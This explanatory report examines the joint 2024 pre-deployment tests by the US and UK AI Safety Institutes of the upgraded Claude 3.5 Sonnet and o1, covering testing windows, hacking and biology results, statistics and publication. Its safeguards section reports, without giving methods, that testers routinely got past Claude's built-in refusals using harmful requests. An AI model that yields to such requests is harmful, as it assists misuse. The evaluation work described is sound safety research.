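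A methodological objection to the rerun is that staff decided on it after seeing the first full results, and testers who repeat a test until the score improves will tend to report a high number. The objection is weaker here than in a scientific trial, because the institutes wanted to find the model's best performance and made the additional repairs on the practice tasks. However, the published hacking results do not include figures from the first run, so readers cannot tell how much the repairs changed the scores.

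### What the o1 snapshot could show

The o1 snapshot's trouble with tools and formatting matters most in agent tests. If the model writes the right command in the wrong format, the command doesn't run. The agent then has to detect the error and try again, which uses up some of its limited messages. Both institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple mechanisms to help the agent recover from such errors.

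METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, also received an early version of o1, but had no information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training. The model seemed to do worse than one already on the market when METR tested it with simple agent software. After METR adapted the software, in part by having it choose between six options at each step, o1 did better than the other model had done with the simple software, and about as well as people given two hours per task. Even then, according to OpenAI, METR judged that around 70 percent of the failures it observed were probably spurious.

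METR and the institutes may have had different snapshots, so the 70 percent figure cannot be applied to the joint tests. METR's work shows that a few changes to the surrounding software could reverse a comparison between o1 and another model, which could also affect UK AISI's hacking results. On tasks that a technical person without security training should manage, o1 had a Pass@10 of 79 percent, against 90 percent for the upgraded Claude. US AISI and UK AISI treat that gap as within the margin of error. Even if the gap had been larger, o1 might have scored lower because of formatting mistakes rather than weaker hacking skills.

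Because of the missing safeguards, the snapshot might have answered harmful requests that the released model would refuse, so tests on it could exaggerate the help an ordinary user would get. The tool faults could make the model look less capable than it was. The two effects do not cancel out, because what a model is able to do is different from what the public can get it to do. A released version with better tool use and stronger safeguards could have been both more capable and harder to misuse than the one the institutes tested.

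The o1 exercise covered only three areas and did not test safeguards, possibly because the protections were still incomplete and a successful attack on them would have revealed little about the final set. The institutes do not give this reason, and a shortage of time is also a plausible explanation.

US AISI and UK AISI wrote that their report "makes no claims about the performance of other versions of o1". That disclaimer is a better guide to what they tested than their description elsewhere of "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", which could be taken to mean the public model. OpenAI ran its main risk tests on a "near-final" version and warned that exact scores for the released one might differ, so readers could not rely on the company for results on the finished product either.

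UK AISI said it could not determine how capable o1 might be at hacking at its best, because of time constraints and the limits of the exercise. It had tried only one type of agent and had not specialised it for individual tasks. Both institutes also spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, and a determined attacker might spend more. The tests are therefore good evidence of the abilities o1 showed, but much weaker evidence that it lacked others.

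### How long the institutes had

No public source gives the length of the testing window for either the upgraded Claude or o1. Both joint reports mention only "a limited period of access", and NIST used almost the same phrase in its summary of the o1 test. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024 confirms that the institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude before release, but doesn't give dates or describe their access.

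The joint report gives Claude's release date as 22 October 2024 in its introduction but as 10 October in its description of the tested model. The first date is correct. NIST also gave it, and the model's technical name, which appears in the same sentence as the wrong date, ends in 20241022. That sentence describes a release, and nothing else indicates that 10 October was the day the snapshot arrived, so the date doesn't establish a 12-day window before release.

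Other dates set loose upper limits on testing time. NIST announced the American agreement with Anthropic on 29 August, 54 days before the release of the upgraded Claude. If US AISI received nothing before the agreement, it had less than eight weeks to test the model. For o1, OpenAI gave its outside experts snapshots from October until early December. If the institutes had access during the same period, they had at most about nine weeks. The actual times were probably much shorter, since the institutes often mention how little time they had.

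UK AISI called its quick automated tests Tier 1, the tests with more manual work Tier 2, and full expert red teaming and human uplift studies Tier 3. When planning, it estimated that Tiers 1 and 2 would take one to two weeks each, so it could have completed both in sequence in two to four weeks, before starting any Tier 3 work.

| Testing window | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Tier 1, including the report if all goes quickly | Tier 2, unless it starts before the Tier 1 results are in |
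| Two weeks | Tier 1 at its slowest, or Tiers 1 and 2 at their fastest | Any delay or large repair in a two-tier test |
| Four weeks | Tiers 1 and 2, both at their slowest | Most Tier 3 work, though a small study might fit if the earlier tiers finish quickly |

The institute described the tiers as a pilot and an "ideal end state", so the autumn tests may not have followed them, but the published work on o1 looks mostly like Tier 1, with some expert reading of the records on the American side. UK AISI wrote that it would need more time to probe the model manually. In the Claude exercise it had time for attacks on the safeguards and some expert probing in the hacking tests, which suggests a longer window, a snapshot with fewer faults, or both. The second full run of o1 makes a window of only a few days unlikely, but anything from one week to several would fit the evidence.

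The institutes may also have had other work in progress. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024, before the release of o1, that UK AISI had conducted "several joint testing exercises" with the US government since April. The institutes had published only one by the end of November. The others could have included the o1 test, which may have been under way by then, and the exercise on a public model promised in the memorandum. UK AISI could run several exercises at once because it had ready-made tests, but its experts still had to divide their time between them.

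Better figures exist for other models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects testing windows published by developers and testers. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some entries by hand. The table shows a selection, with the two joint tests added.

| Model and release | Tester | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
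| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited period" |
| o1, December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited period" |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release |
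| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |

These figures are not fully comparable, because some count days of work and others count days between first access and release, which testers could not necessarily use in full. miclchen points out that many companies never disclose a window, so the published cases may not be typical. Still, the published cases make it plausible that the institutes had only a week or two in 2024. The British windows of three to eight days in 2025 and 2026 would have been too short for anything beyond Tier 1 on the institute's own estimates, unless it had become much faster by then.

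Charnock and colleagues compared such windows with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign. Under the code, at least 20 business days (four working weeks) is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, and usually lack the time to design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that went wrong. The o1 exercise is a partial exception, since the institutes adapted their agents and repeated the full set of tests. But the institutes also wrote that more time and resources would have produced clearer results.

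Developers have reasons to keep the window short, because a longer test can delay a release and company staff have to supervise it. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change considerably during 20 business days, leaving testers with results for a version the developer has replaced. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. For example, testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers need fewer attempts to get a precise score. More documents about the model would help less, because testers in a hurry have no time to read them.

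In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI said they also planned to test models more extensively after release, as far as their agreements allowed. Such tests can find dangers that the first round missed, but only after the public has access to the model.

### Testing an earlier model as a proxy

To gain time, UK AISI was also considering doing most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one the developer intended to release. Testers could spend several weeks on the proxy, including time for slow work such as expert red teaming. When the near-final snapshot arrived, they would run a shorter set of tests to check whether the results still held. UK AISI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to define "similar" precisely or how to confirm that results from one model applied to the other.

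UK AISI ran additional tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had released 12 weeks before o1. It found that o1-preview could warn a user when a hacking technique might set off security alerts and advise on how to avoid them. UK AISI did not report repeating this test on o1. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI instead inferred from o1's stronger performance on automated tasks that it was "likely to demonstrate a similar capability".

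That inference is reasonable for a successor from the same family, but an earlier model can still be a misleading proxy. On Cybench, US AISI measured a Pass@10 of 45 percent for o1 and 35 percent for o1-preview, so a tester relying on o1-preview would have underestimated o1. The same tester would have overestimated o1 on the university-level tasks in OpenAI's own hacking challenges, where o1 solved 13 percent and o1-preview 25 percent with 12 attempts per task. OpenAI attributed that gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

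## How the tests were divided between the institutes, October to December 2024

In the autumn tests, both institutes tested both models in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and both tested the safeguards of the upgraded Claude. No public document names a lead institute for any risk domain. They divided the work by type of test, with US AISI relying mostly on public tests and UK AISI combining public tests with private ones. Unlike US AISI, UK AISI withheld its findings on biology.

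### The division by domain and instrument

In both the Claude and o1 reports, US AISI and UK AISI write that each "ran independent tests" and that they worked together to improve their methods and interpret the findings. NIST called the tests "separate but complementary". MLex put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), and called the testing "parallel" in the summary beneath it.

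The institutes had little reason to split the domains, because each one's remit covered nearly all of them. UK AISI lists its subjects as cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards. The White House (2024) gave US AISI the lead within the American government on unclassified testing for almost the same risks, in a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024. An institute that left hacking or biology to the other would have had to rely on a foreign government for findings its own government wanted.

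The order in which the reports present the institutes' work probably doesn't show who led. In the Claude report, British work comes first in the parts on hacking and safeguards, and American work comes first in the part on software. In the o1 report, American work comes first on hacking as well. If the order reflected leadership, the institutes would have had to swap roles on hacking within two months, and nothing else suggests that they did. They may have privately agreed on who would lead in each domain, but separate assignments appear in the public record only in 2025.

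| Model and domain | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: biology | LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions | Tests and findings unpublished |
| Claude: hacking | Cybench, 40 public tasks | 47 tasks (32 private, 15 public), plus expert probing |
| Claude: software and AI development | MLAgentBench, nine public tasks | 14 families of tasks, some public and some private |
| Claude: safeguards | Public requests, with mostly public test material and some from UK AISI | Public and private material |
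| o1: biology | LAB-Bench, with some questions rewritten as open-ended | Tests and findings unpublished |
| o1: hacking | Cybench, plus expert review of the records | The same mix of 47 tasks |
| o1: software and AI development | MLAgentBench | A revised set of public and private tasks |
| o1: safeguards | Not covered | Not covered |

The apparent American lead on biology in the table comes from what the institutes chose to publish. US AISI and UK AISI state in both reports that they each assessed the model's ability to help with biological research, so UK AISI presumably had findings that it withheld. The institutes do not describe the British biology tests in either report, so outsiders cannot tell whether they overlapped with the American ones.

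### Public and private tests

Public tests often come with human results for comparison. LAB-Bench reports how PhD-level biologists did on its questions, and Cybench records how long the first human team took to solve each task in the original competition. Outsiders can also examine the tasks and run them on other models. The main weakness of public tests is that the answers are on the internet, so a developer may have trained its model on them.

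UK AISI wrote private hacking tasks with help from outside specialists, partly to reduce this risk. Private tasks can also represent particular kinds of misuse that no public competition covers. However, outsiders have to trust the institute's judgement about how hard and realistic the tasks are. UK AISI had expert reviewers grade each hacking task on a scale from 0 (no security skills) to 6 (the skills of a well-resourced state). Most tasks were at level 1, "technical non-expert" (such as a software engineer without security training), or level 2, "cybersecurity apprentice" (someone with one to three years of professional experience). None was above level 4.

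US AISI and UK AISI report one attempt to measure the effect of leaked answers, in which UK AISI compared the upgraded Claude's results on public and private hacking tasks. The model did slightly worse on the private ones. Leaked answers could explain this, but so could a difference in difficulty, since there were few tasks of each kind and the reviewers knew which tasks they were grading. UK AISI concluded only that leaks were unlikely to account for its broad findings.

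The division between public American tests and private British ones was not strict. NIST described the British software tests as "privately developed", but UK AISI had adapted just over half of the task families from METR and acknowledged that some of its tasks were public. US AISI altered the public tests it used, fixing bugs in Cybench, dropping four of MLAgentBench's 13 tasks and expanding the instructions for the rest. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with other researchers' scores on the standard versions.

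Neither institute has explained why it chose its tests. The most likely reason is that the UK AI Safety Institute started earlier and had time to build its own. It wrote in November 2024 that building them had taken "thousands of hours". US AISI could start with public tests straight away.

### What the institutes shared

The two institutes built their agents on the same basic loop and gave them much the same tools: a command line, Python, a file editor and, for hacking, a program for analysing compiled software. Both ran the hacking agents on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. US AISI rebuilt Cybench and MLAgentBench to run on UK AISI's Inspect software. UK AISI released more of its testing software in June 2026.

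The institutes' reference models only partly overlapped. In the Claude exercise, US AISI compared the new model's biology and hacking results with those of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and older GPT-4o. UK AISI left out o1-preview, which tied for the highest score in US AISI's hacking test, so the "best reference model" was not always chosen from the same group. In the o1 exercise, both institutes used o1-preview and the two versions of Claude.

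The advice on method is visible in a few places in the reports. US AISI used some of UK AISI's material in its safeguards tests. It also sorted the Cybench tasks using UK AISI's classification of nine hacking skills and found that they mainly tested two, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. UK AISI's own tasks covered those two skills, work on networks and operating systems, and the planning and execution of longer attacks. Neither institute tested social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or knowledge of critical infrastructure, which are also in the classification.

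### Results in biology

US AISI used five of LAB-Bench's eight categories, with 1,166 questions in total on DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. The human experts had been able to use software for the questions on sequences and cloning, so US AISI gave the models a Python program with standard biology packages for those two categories.

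With these tools, the upgraded Claude did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on tables, and significantly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. The tools clearly helped with sequences but not with cloning. o1 also matched the experts on tables and fell short in the other four categories, though it came close on sequences. On cloning, it reached the experts' level when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. There were only 33 cloning questions, so that result is rough.

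For o1, US AISI also tested whether multiple-choice questions overstate a model's ability by letting it eliminate wrong answers. It rewrote 200 sequence questions as open-ended ones, in five groups of 40. o1 and most of the reference models scored lower on the new versions, except in one group, where the format made little difference. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for a DNA length of 379, so the drop would be smaller if near misses earned credit.

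In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI caution that these tests covered practical research and not knowledge of "unequivocally risky activities" such as biological weapons. The published results therefore don't show how much the model knows about such activities, which is the question that most concerns governments. UK AISI withheld some of its findings, and any results on this question would be among them.

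### Results in software and AI development

MLAgentBench measures how much an agent can improve a machine-learning program. US AISI scored the unimproved program at 0 percent and the best human result at 100 percent. UK AISI's tasks ranged from fixing a faulty server to removing duplicates from a large dataset, and took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours. UK AISI also included general reasoning tasks, such as finding information on the web. UK AISI's figures in the table are average success rates on a single attempt.

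| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: MLAgentBench | 57% | 48% (original Claude) | 48% | 49% (o1-preview and upgraded Claude) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% (original Claude) | 50% | 67% (upgraded Claude) |
| UK: machine learning | 5% | 0% (original Claude and GPT-4o) | 2% | 2% (upgraded Claude) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% (GPT-4o) | 57% | 58% (o1-preview) |

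US AISI and UK AISI reported that the upgraded Claude's lead in the American test was not statistically significant. Their detailed results give the original Claude's score as 46 percent, not 48. The upgraded model's average fell from 57 percent in the first report to 49 percent in the second. Between the two exercises, US AISI raised the limit on attempts from five to ten and the limit on messages from 60 to 100. The second average also covers only eight tasks, although the text mentions nine. Removing the missing task from the first average would not have lowered it, so the fall must come from the new rules, the agent or chance.

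o1's largest deficit was in British software engineering, where it trailed the upgraded Claude by 17 points. About seven of those points came from one family of tasks, "Bugged Tools", in which the agent has to work with tools that may be faulty. o1 solved 24 percent of these and Claude 72 percent. The snapshot's own trouble with tools may well explain part of this gap. With ten attempts, o1 came out slightly ahead of Claude across the British tasks that take an expert less than an hour (84 percent against 81 percent). A reader who saw only the single-attempt scores for software would get a worse impression of o1 than one who saw both.

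### Results on safeguards

Both institutes found that users could routinely get around the upgraded Claude's built-in safeguards, and both considered this consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. This was the institutes' clearest agreement in either exercise. NIST noted that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, so the result alone could not show how risky the model was.

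The two institutes used some of the same harmful requests from a public collection, and UK AISI also wrote a private set in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institutes marked the answers differently. UK AISI mostly recorded whether the model had complied, while US AISI rated how helpful each answer was from 1 to 5. A model that gave many vague answers could therefore do badly on the UK measure but fairly well on the US one. This meant the institutes could agree that the safeguards were weak but could not tell whether they had found the same degree of weakness.

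According to the appendix on marking, US AISI rated the answers with a non-public, helpful-only version of the upgraded Claude, because an ordinary model might have refused to read harmful ones. Anthropic had therefore given the US institute a model that ordinary customers could not get. US AISI and UK AISI do not say when Anthropic supplied this version, whether UK AISI also had it, or whether either institute used it to test the model's abilities.

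### The hacking results as a worked example

Hacking is the best domain for comparing the institutes, because both published detailed Pass@10 scores. The table shows the scores of the tested model and the best reference model in the same test, along with the standard error of the tested model's score. The numbers of tasks in the British rows are calculated from the percentages.

| Test | Tested model | Best reference model | Standard error |
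|---|---|---|---|
| US, Claude | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 35% (14 of 40): original Claude and o1-preview | 7 points |
| UK non-expert level, Claude | 90% (26 of 29) | 82% (24 of 29): original Claude | 6 points |
| UK apprentice level, Claude | 36% (5 of 14) | 29% (4 of 14): original Claude | 13 points |
| US, o1 | 45% (18 of 40) | 35% (14 of 40): upgraded Claude and o1-preview | 8 points |
| UK non-expert level, o1 | 79% | 90%: upgraded Claude | 8 points, if there were again 29 tasks |
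| UK apprentice level, o1 | 46% (6 of 13) | 46% (6 of 13): upgraded Claude | 14 points |

For tasks that a model either solves or fails, the standard error depends only on the share solved, p, and the number of tasks, n. For the upgraded Claude's 13 out of 40:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.074, or about 7 points

A different selection of 40 similar tasks could easily have produced a score between 25 and 40 percent. The upgraded Claude was 2.5 points behind the best reference models in the American test and led by seven points at apprentice level in the British test. Each gap amounts to one task, and neither is evidence of a difference in ability.

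In the American tests, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 tasks and the upgraded Claude solved 35 percent. That gap is smaller than the combined error of 11 points that would apply if the models had attempted separate sets of tasks, but they attempted the same ones, so it is fairer to compare them task by task. o1 solved every task that any reference model solved, so its whole lead over Claude came from four tasks that Claude did not solve. If the two models were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favor either model, and the chance of all four favoring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight, which makes the result suggestive but weak evidence that o1 was better.

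OpenAI's o1 solved three tasks that none of the reference models solved, all involving cryptography. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 generally performed on par with the reference models, except in cryptography. That is a fair reading, though the exception rests on very few tasks.

UK AISI found no such advantage. o1 solved none of the institute's vulnerability tasks that all the other models had failed. On non-expert tasks, it scored lower than the upgraded Claude, but the gap was only about as large as the combined error. On the published evidence, o1 could have been better than Claude at cryptography, worse at simpler tasks, or about equal overall.

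The o1 report is also inconsistent about the British apprentice tasks. US AISI and UK AISI give o1 a score of 46 percent in the summary of the hacking tests but 36 percent in the detailed results, and NIST's summary repeats the lower figure. The detailed section refers to 13 tasks, and six out of 13 is 46 percent, while no whole number out of 13 gives 36 percent. Someone may have mistakenly copied the 36 percent from o1's score for finding vulnerabilities at apprentice level, which is the same. But this doesn't prove that 46 percent is correct, because the report also gives a score of 60 percent for a group of three tasks, which is impossible too. With either score, the gap between o1 and Claude was at most one or two tasks.

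In the first British test, the upgraded Claude solved 90 percent of the non-expert tasks and GPT-4o solved 52 percent, a gap large enough to be meaningful, at more than three times its combined error. In the American test, Claude solved 13 of the 40 Cybench tasks at least once and GPT-4o solved 12, so they looked almost equal. All four models solved the same 12 tasks, and none solved another 25, so only three tasks could distinguish the models by this measure. The gap was somewhat wider in the single-attempt scores, which were 26.5 percent for Claude and 19 percent for GPT-4o.

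Repeating the American test also shifted the results slightly. Between the first and second reports, the upgraded Claude rose from 13 tasks to 14, the original Claude fell from 14 to 13, and GPT-4o fell from 12 to 11. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge that the standard errors do not cover changes in the agent's design. A difference of one task in 40 can therefore disappear or reverse without any change in the models. The scores are also out of date. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Anthropic's April 2026 model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

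In the Claude exercise, UK AISI supplemented the automated scores with expert testing. Specialists gave the model hints or corrected its course on three tasks to measure how much help it needed. On one difficult task, Claude found two of the three vulnerabilities but could not exploit the essential one, even with further hints. On another, it made a correct plan but failed to carry it out.

### The part played by US security agencies

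Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), along with US AISI's own experts, read the Cybench records of both o1 and the reference models. According to US AISI and UK AISI, these reviewers gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and on what each model's strengths and weaknesses might mean for real attacks. The report does not set out those opinions separately, so readers cannot tell whether the agencies considered the new cryptographic ability important.

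NIST says experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests of o1, but does not describe what they did. Neither the Claude report nor NIST's summary of it mentions outside agencies. Between the two reports, on 20 November 2024, US AISI announced the TRAINS taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the initial members included the Defense Department with the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security with CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. All the agencies that helped with o1 belonged to the taskforce, though NIST does not say their help came through it.

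The American government divided the domains among its own agencies. In its October memorandum, the White House put US AISI in charge of voluntary unclassified testing for hacking, biology, chemical weapons and autonomous behaviour. It gave nuclear risks to the Energy Department, which may explain why neither joint report has a section on nuclear weapons. It also told the NSA to develop classified tests of hacking ability within 120 days. The agencies had to share test results with US AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.

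The memorandum also gave US AISI 180 days to seek to test at least two advanced models before their release. The tests had to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, malicious autonomous behaviour, and the automated development of other dangerous models. The o1 exercise covered much of that list. The list did not include safeguards, so US AISI could leave them out and still follow the instruction, although there is no evidence that it left them out for this reason.

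Nobody has disclosed whether the NSA ran classified tests on o1. Reading the records of public hacking tasks is a much smaller job than running classified tests, and CISA and NSA experts could do it without revealing secret methods to OpenAI. The British reports on hacking tests name no intelligence or security agency.

### Cross-checking or parallel work

Running separate tests was arguably useful. The two teams used different tasks and agents, and neither found that the upgraded Claude was clearly better at hacking than models already on sale. One team could have missed a large jump because its tasks were badly chosen or its agent was faulty, but two teams working independently were less likely to both miss it. When the results differed, as they did for o1, they also showed the risk of relying on one test. Officials might have concluded that o1 was the best model on the market at hacking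 if they had seen only the American results, or that it was no better than Claude if they had seen only the British ones.

The case against this division is that the institutes had no common measure for explaining a disagreement. When o1 led in one test and trailed in the other, the cause could have been the tasks, the agents, the snapshot's faults or chance. To find out, one institute would have had to run some of the other's tasks with its own agent. Cybench was public and already adapted to British software, so this was technically possible. Neither report describes such an exchange of hacking tasks, or combines the American and British scores into a single estimate.

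*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a separate pilot in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released openly, and their technical experts met weekly. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured a score of 89.9 percent, well below the others. The three institutes shared code and records and traced the gap to limits on the length of answers and to the way the software read them. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for the American institute and 94.8 percent for the British one.

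In a pilot reading test, the same model scored 82.7 for the US institute and 73.3 for the UK institute. The US team had told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the UK team had used basic ones. Although both teams used the same questions, the gap was about as large as o1's lead in the US hacking test and its deficit in the UK one. For results to be comparable, institutes therefore need to agree on how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, as well as on the test, or at least report results for several levels of effort. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested settling such methods before testing begins.

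On this evidence, the institutes could use the joint exercises to cross-check their answers to broad questions, such as whether a new model was far more dangerous than its predecessors or whether its safeguards held, but not to settle finer ones, such as which of two leading models was better at hacking. This served governments reasonably well, because they mostly needed answers to the broad questions. Developers had more reason to be dissatisfied, because a company that receives two sets of results needs to know whether a difference between them comes from a problem in its model or in the testers' software. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes, even while submitting their models for testing.

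## How the joint reports were written and cleared for publication

UK AISI generally drafts its report and gets the draft approved before it has a model to test. It calls this preregistration, a term from medicine and psychology, where researchers record a study's plan before they collect data.

### Drafting before the test

According to UK AISI's October 2024 essay, a preregistration covers the relevant literature, the ways an ability could lead to harm, the tasks, the comparison scores, the marking rules and the planned analysis. It also gives guidelines for getting the best performance from the model and describes the general form of the results, including the "headline statements to be expected".

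Both joint reports give the British hacking results in almost exactly the same form, stating the share of apprentice-level tasks that the new model solved and the share that the best reference model solved. Staff could easily have written these sentences in advance with blanks for the figures, but the similarity doesn't prove that they did.

Choosing the headline measure before seeing the scores stops testers from picking whichever gives the most striking result. In the British software tests, for example, testers could have made o1 look either weaker or stronger than the upgraded Claude by choosing between single-attempt and ten-attempt scores after seeing both.

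UK AISI's stated aims are more practical. It wants its teams to know what the report will look like, and its research directors and outside advisers to have time to comment. Staff can replace a badly designed test if an adviser spots it a month before the snapshot arrives, but if the adviser spots it in the week of the release, they can do little more than add a caveat.

UK AISI preregisters its tests but keeps the plans internal, so only its own staff and advisers can check whether a report departed from them. In this respect its preregistration is weaker than that of medical researchers, who usually post their plans in a public register so that outsiders can compare them with the published paper. There is no public evidence that US AISI preregistered its tests.

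A draft with blanks for the results also doesn't specify how high a result would have to be to cause alarm. UK AISI described defining in advance which results would cross a threshold for dangerous ability as a longer-term ambition. The joint reports instead mostly compare the new model with reference models.

### Findings for the developer first, the public later

US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their "initial findings" before the upgraded Claude came out, and did the same with OpenAI before o1 came out. They do not say how many days before release this was, or whether the companies received a draft report, a set of scores or a briefing. NIST's summaries leave out the word "initial", which makes the feedback sound more complete than it may have been.

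| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial findings go to the developer | Before 22 October 2024 | Before 5 December 2024 |
| Developer releases the model | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Institutes publish the joint report | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Time from release to report | 28 days | 13 days |

Staff had written at least part of each report by the time the model was released. Both reports list the steps of the exercise "during this period" of access, and the last step is preparing a report on the findings. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI also write that the snapshot lacked some protections that "will be implemented" in the public version, although that version had been out for 13 days when the report was published. Staff probably wrote that sentence before the public version's release on 5 December and didn't update it.

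The institutes do not explain why the second report took less than half as long as the first. The second report was a smaller job, with no tests of safeguards, and staff could reuse much of the first text. Some of the reused wording no longer fitted. In its o1 summary, NIST calls o1 "the upgraded model", the phrase it had used for the new Claude. The o1 report refers to three reference models but lists four.

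Each developer received the findings before release and so had a chance to act on them. UK AISI gives the example of a company that strengthens its safeguards after learning of a particular attack. No public document shows that Anthropic or OpenAI changed anything in response to the autumn tests. A company that learns of a weakness days before launch can add a filter or postpone the launch, but it probably cannot retrain the model in time.

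For the public, the delay mattered more with Claude than with o1. Businesses and individuals used the upgraded model for four weeks before they could read that testers from two governments had routinely got around its safeguards. Computer security researchers often give a manufacturer time to repair a flaw before they publish it. That would be a good reason for the 28-day delay if Anthropic had been working on a repair, but neither the company nor the institutes said that it was. The two agencies may simply have needed the time to finish a long technical document. They published it the day before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which may have been their deadline.

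### What the companies published on release day

The companies' own documents disclosed on release day that the tests had taken place, but did not include the results. Anthropic's addendum for the upgraded Claude mentions the joint testing twice, in nearly identical sentences, and gives no results. Anthropic decided that the model did not need the stricter protections its internal policy calls ASL-3, and wrote that this was "based on our analysis". The addendum does not indicate whether the institutes' findings influenced the decision.

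OpenAI mentioned the tests in one sentence of the o1 system card, saying they were "not included in this report", though the card did include findings from METR and Apollo Research. In a later statement published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". It named the two institutes among its testers, but its examples of published findings again came from METR and Apollo.

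OpenAI left out the institutes' findings on o1 even though they were plainly relevant, so it may not have been able to include them. The institutes may have wanted to publish their results first, or may not have finished checking them. An agreement could have prevented OpenAI from speaking for a government body. Any of these would also explain why Anthropic published no results.

### How two agencies wrote one text

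The two institutes wrote the opening pages of each report together and most of the rest separately. They explain that they introduce each area of testing jointly and attribute the methods and findings to one institute or the other. The section headings include the institute's name, as in "UK AISI Cyber Evaluation Results". Within each area, an institute has separate sections on its methods, its results and its ideas for future work.

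This layout let the institutes publish together without having to endorse each other's scores, even when their results supported different conclusions, as they did on o1's hacking ability. The joint text covers only what they had in common, mainly the disclaimer, the general procedure and the reasons for testing each area.

The Claude report has 12 American sections and nine British ones, and the o1 report has nine American and six British. Both reports have three fewer British sections because UK AISI did not fill the three on biology.

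Small signs suggest that the American side assembled the shared text. NIST hosts both reports. The general methods pages use American spellings such as "optimized", whereas UK AISI writes "minimise" in its own essay. Both title pages misname the UK institute's parent department as the Department "of", rather than "for", Science, Innovation and Technology. The disclaimer about commercial products closely resembles one in many NIST publications. None of this shows who decided what the reports said, since both institutes could have controlled the content even if one assembled the text.

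Each institute also posted the short summaries on its own website. NIST notes that UK AISI "cross-posted" them. Each website names its own country's institute first, in otherwise almost identical sentences.

Two agencies read the same text, but both missed the wrong release date for Claude and the two conflicting scores for o1 on apprentice-level hacking tasks. NIST updated its o1 summary on 4 February 2025, but the page still gives the lower of the two scores. These errors do not change the broad findings, but they suggest that the final check was hurried or that nobody was responsible for comparing the summary with the full report.

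### The wording they agreed on

Both reports open with a disclaimer that the results are not a judgment on whether a model is safe to release. The tests were limited, and UK AISI also considered the science too young for testers to certify a model as safe. Its leaders, Ilott and Leung, wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorsed the safety of a particular model.

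A verdict would also have put the institutes in a difficult position. If they had called a model safe, its developer could have used the statement in advertising, and in its defence if something went wrong. If they had called it unsafe, they would have publicly opposed a company whose goodwill they depended on. The reports do not mention these considerations, but officials in both governments must have been aware of them.

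US AISI and UK AISI add that their comparisons between models are only an aid to scientific interpretation and "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". Yet they chose to compare the new model with the best reference model in nearly every key finding in the summaries. This is consistent with their caveat, because a score on 40 hacking tasks can be accurate without showing which model is better at hacking in general. Still, a journalist or customer who reads only the key findings will probably take them as a ranking.

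The disclaimer also covers the products that testers used. Naming software or a supplier does not mean that NIST or the British department recommends it or considers it the best available. Such disclaimers are routine for a measurement agency that deals with many competing companies.

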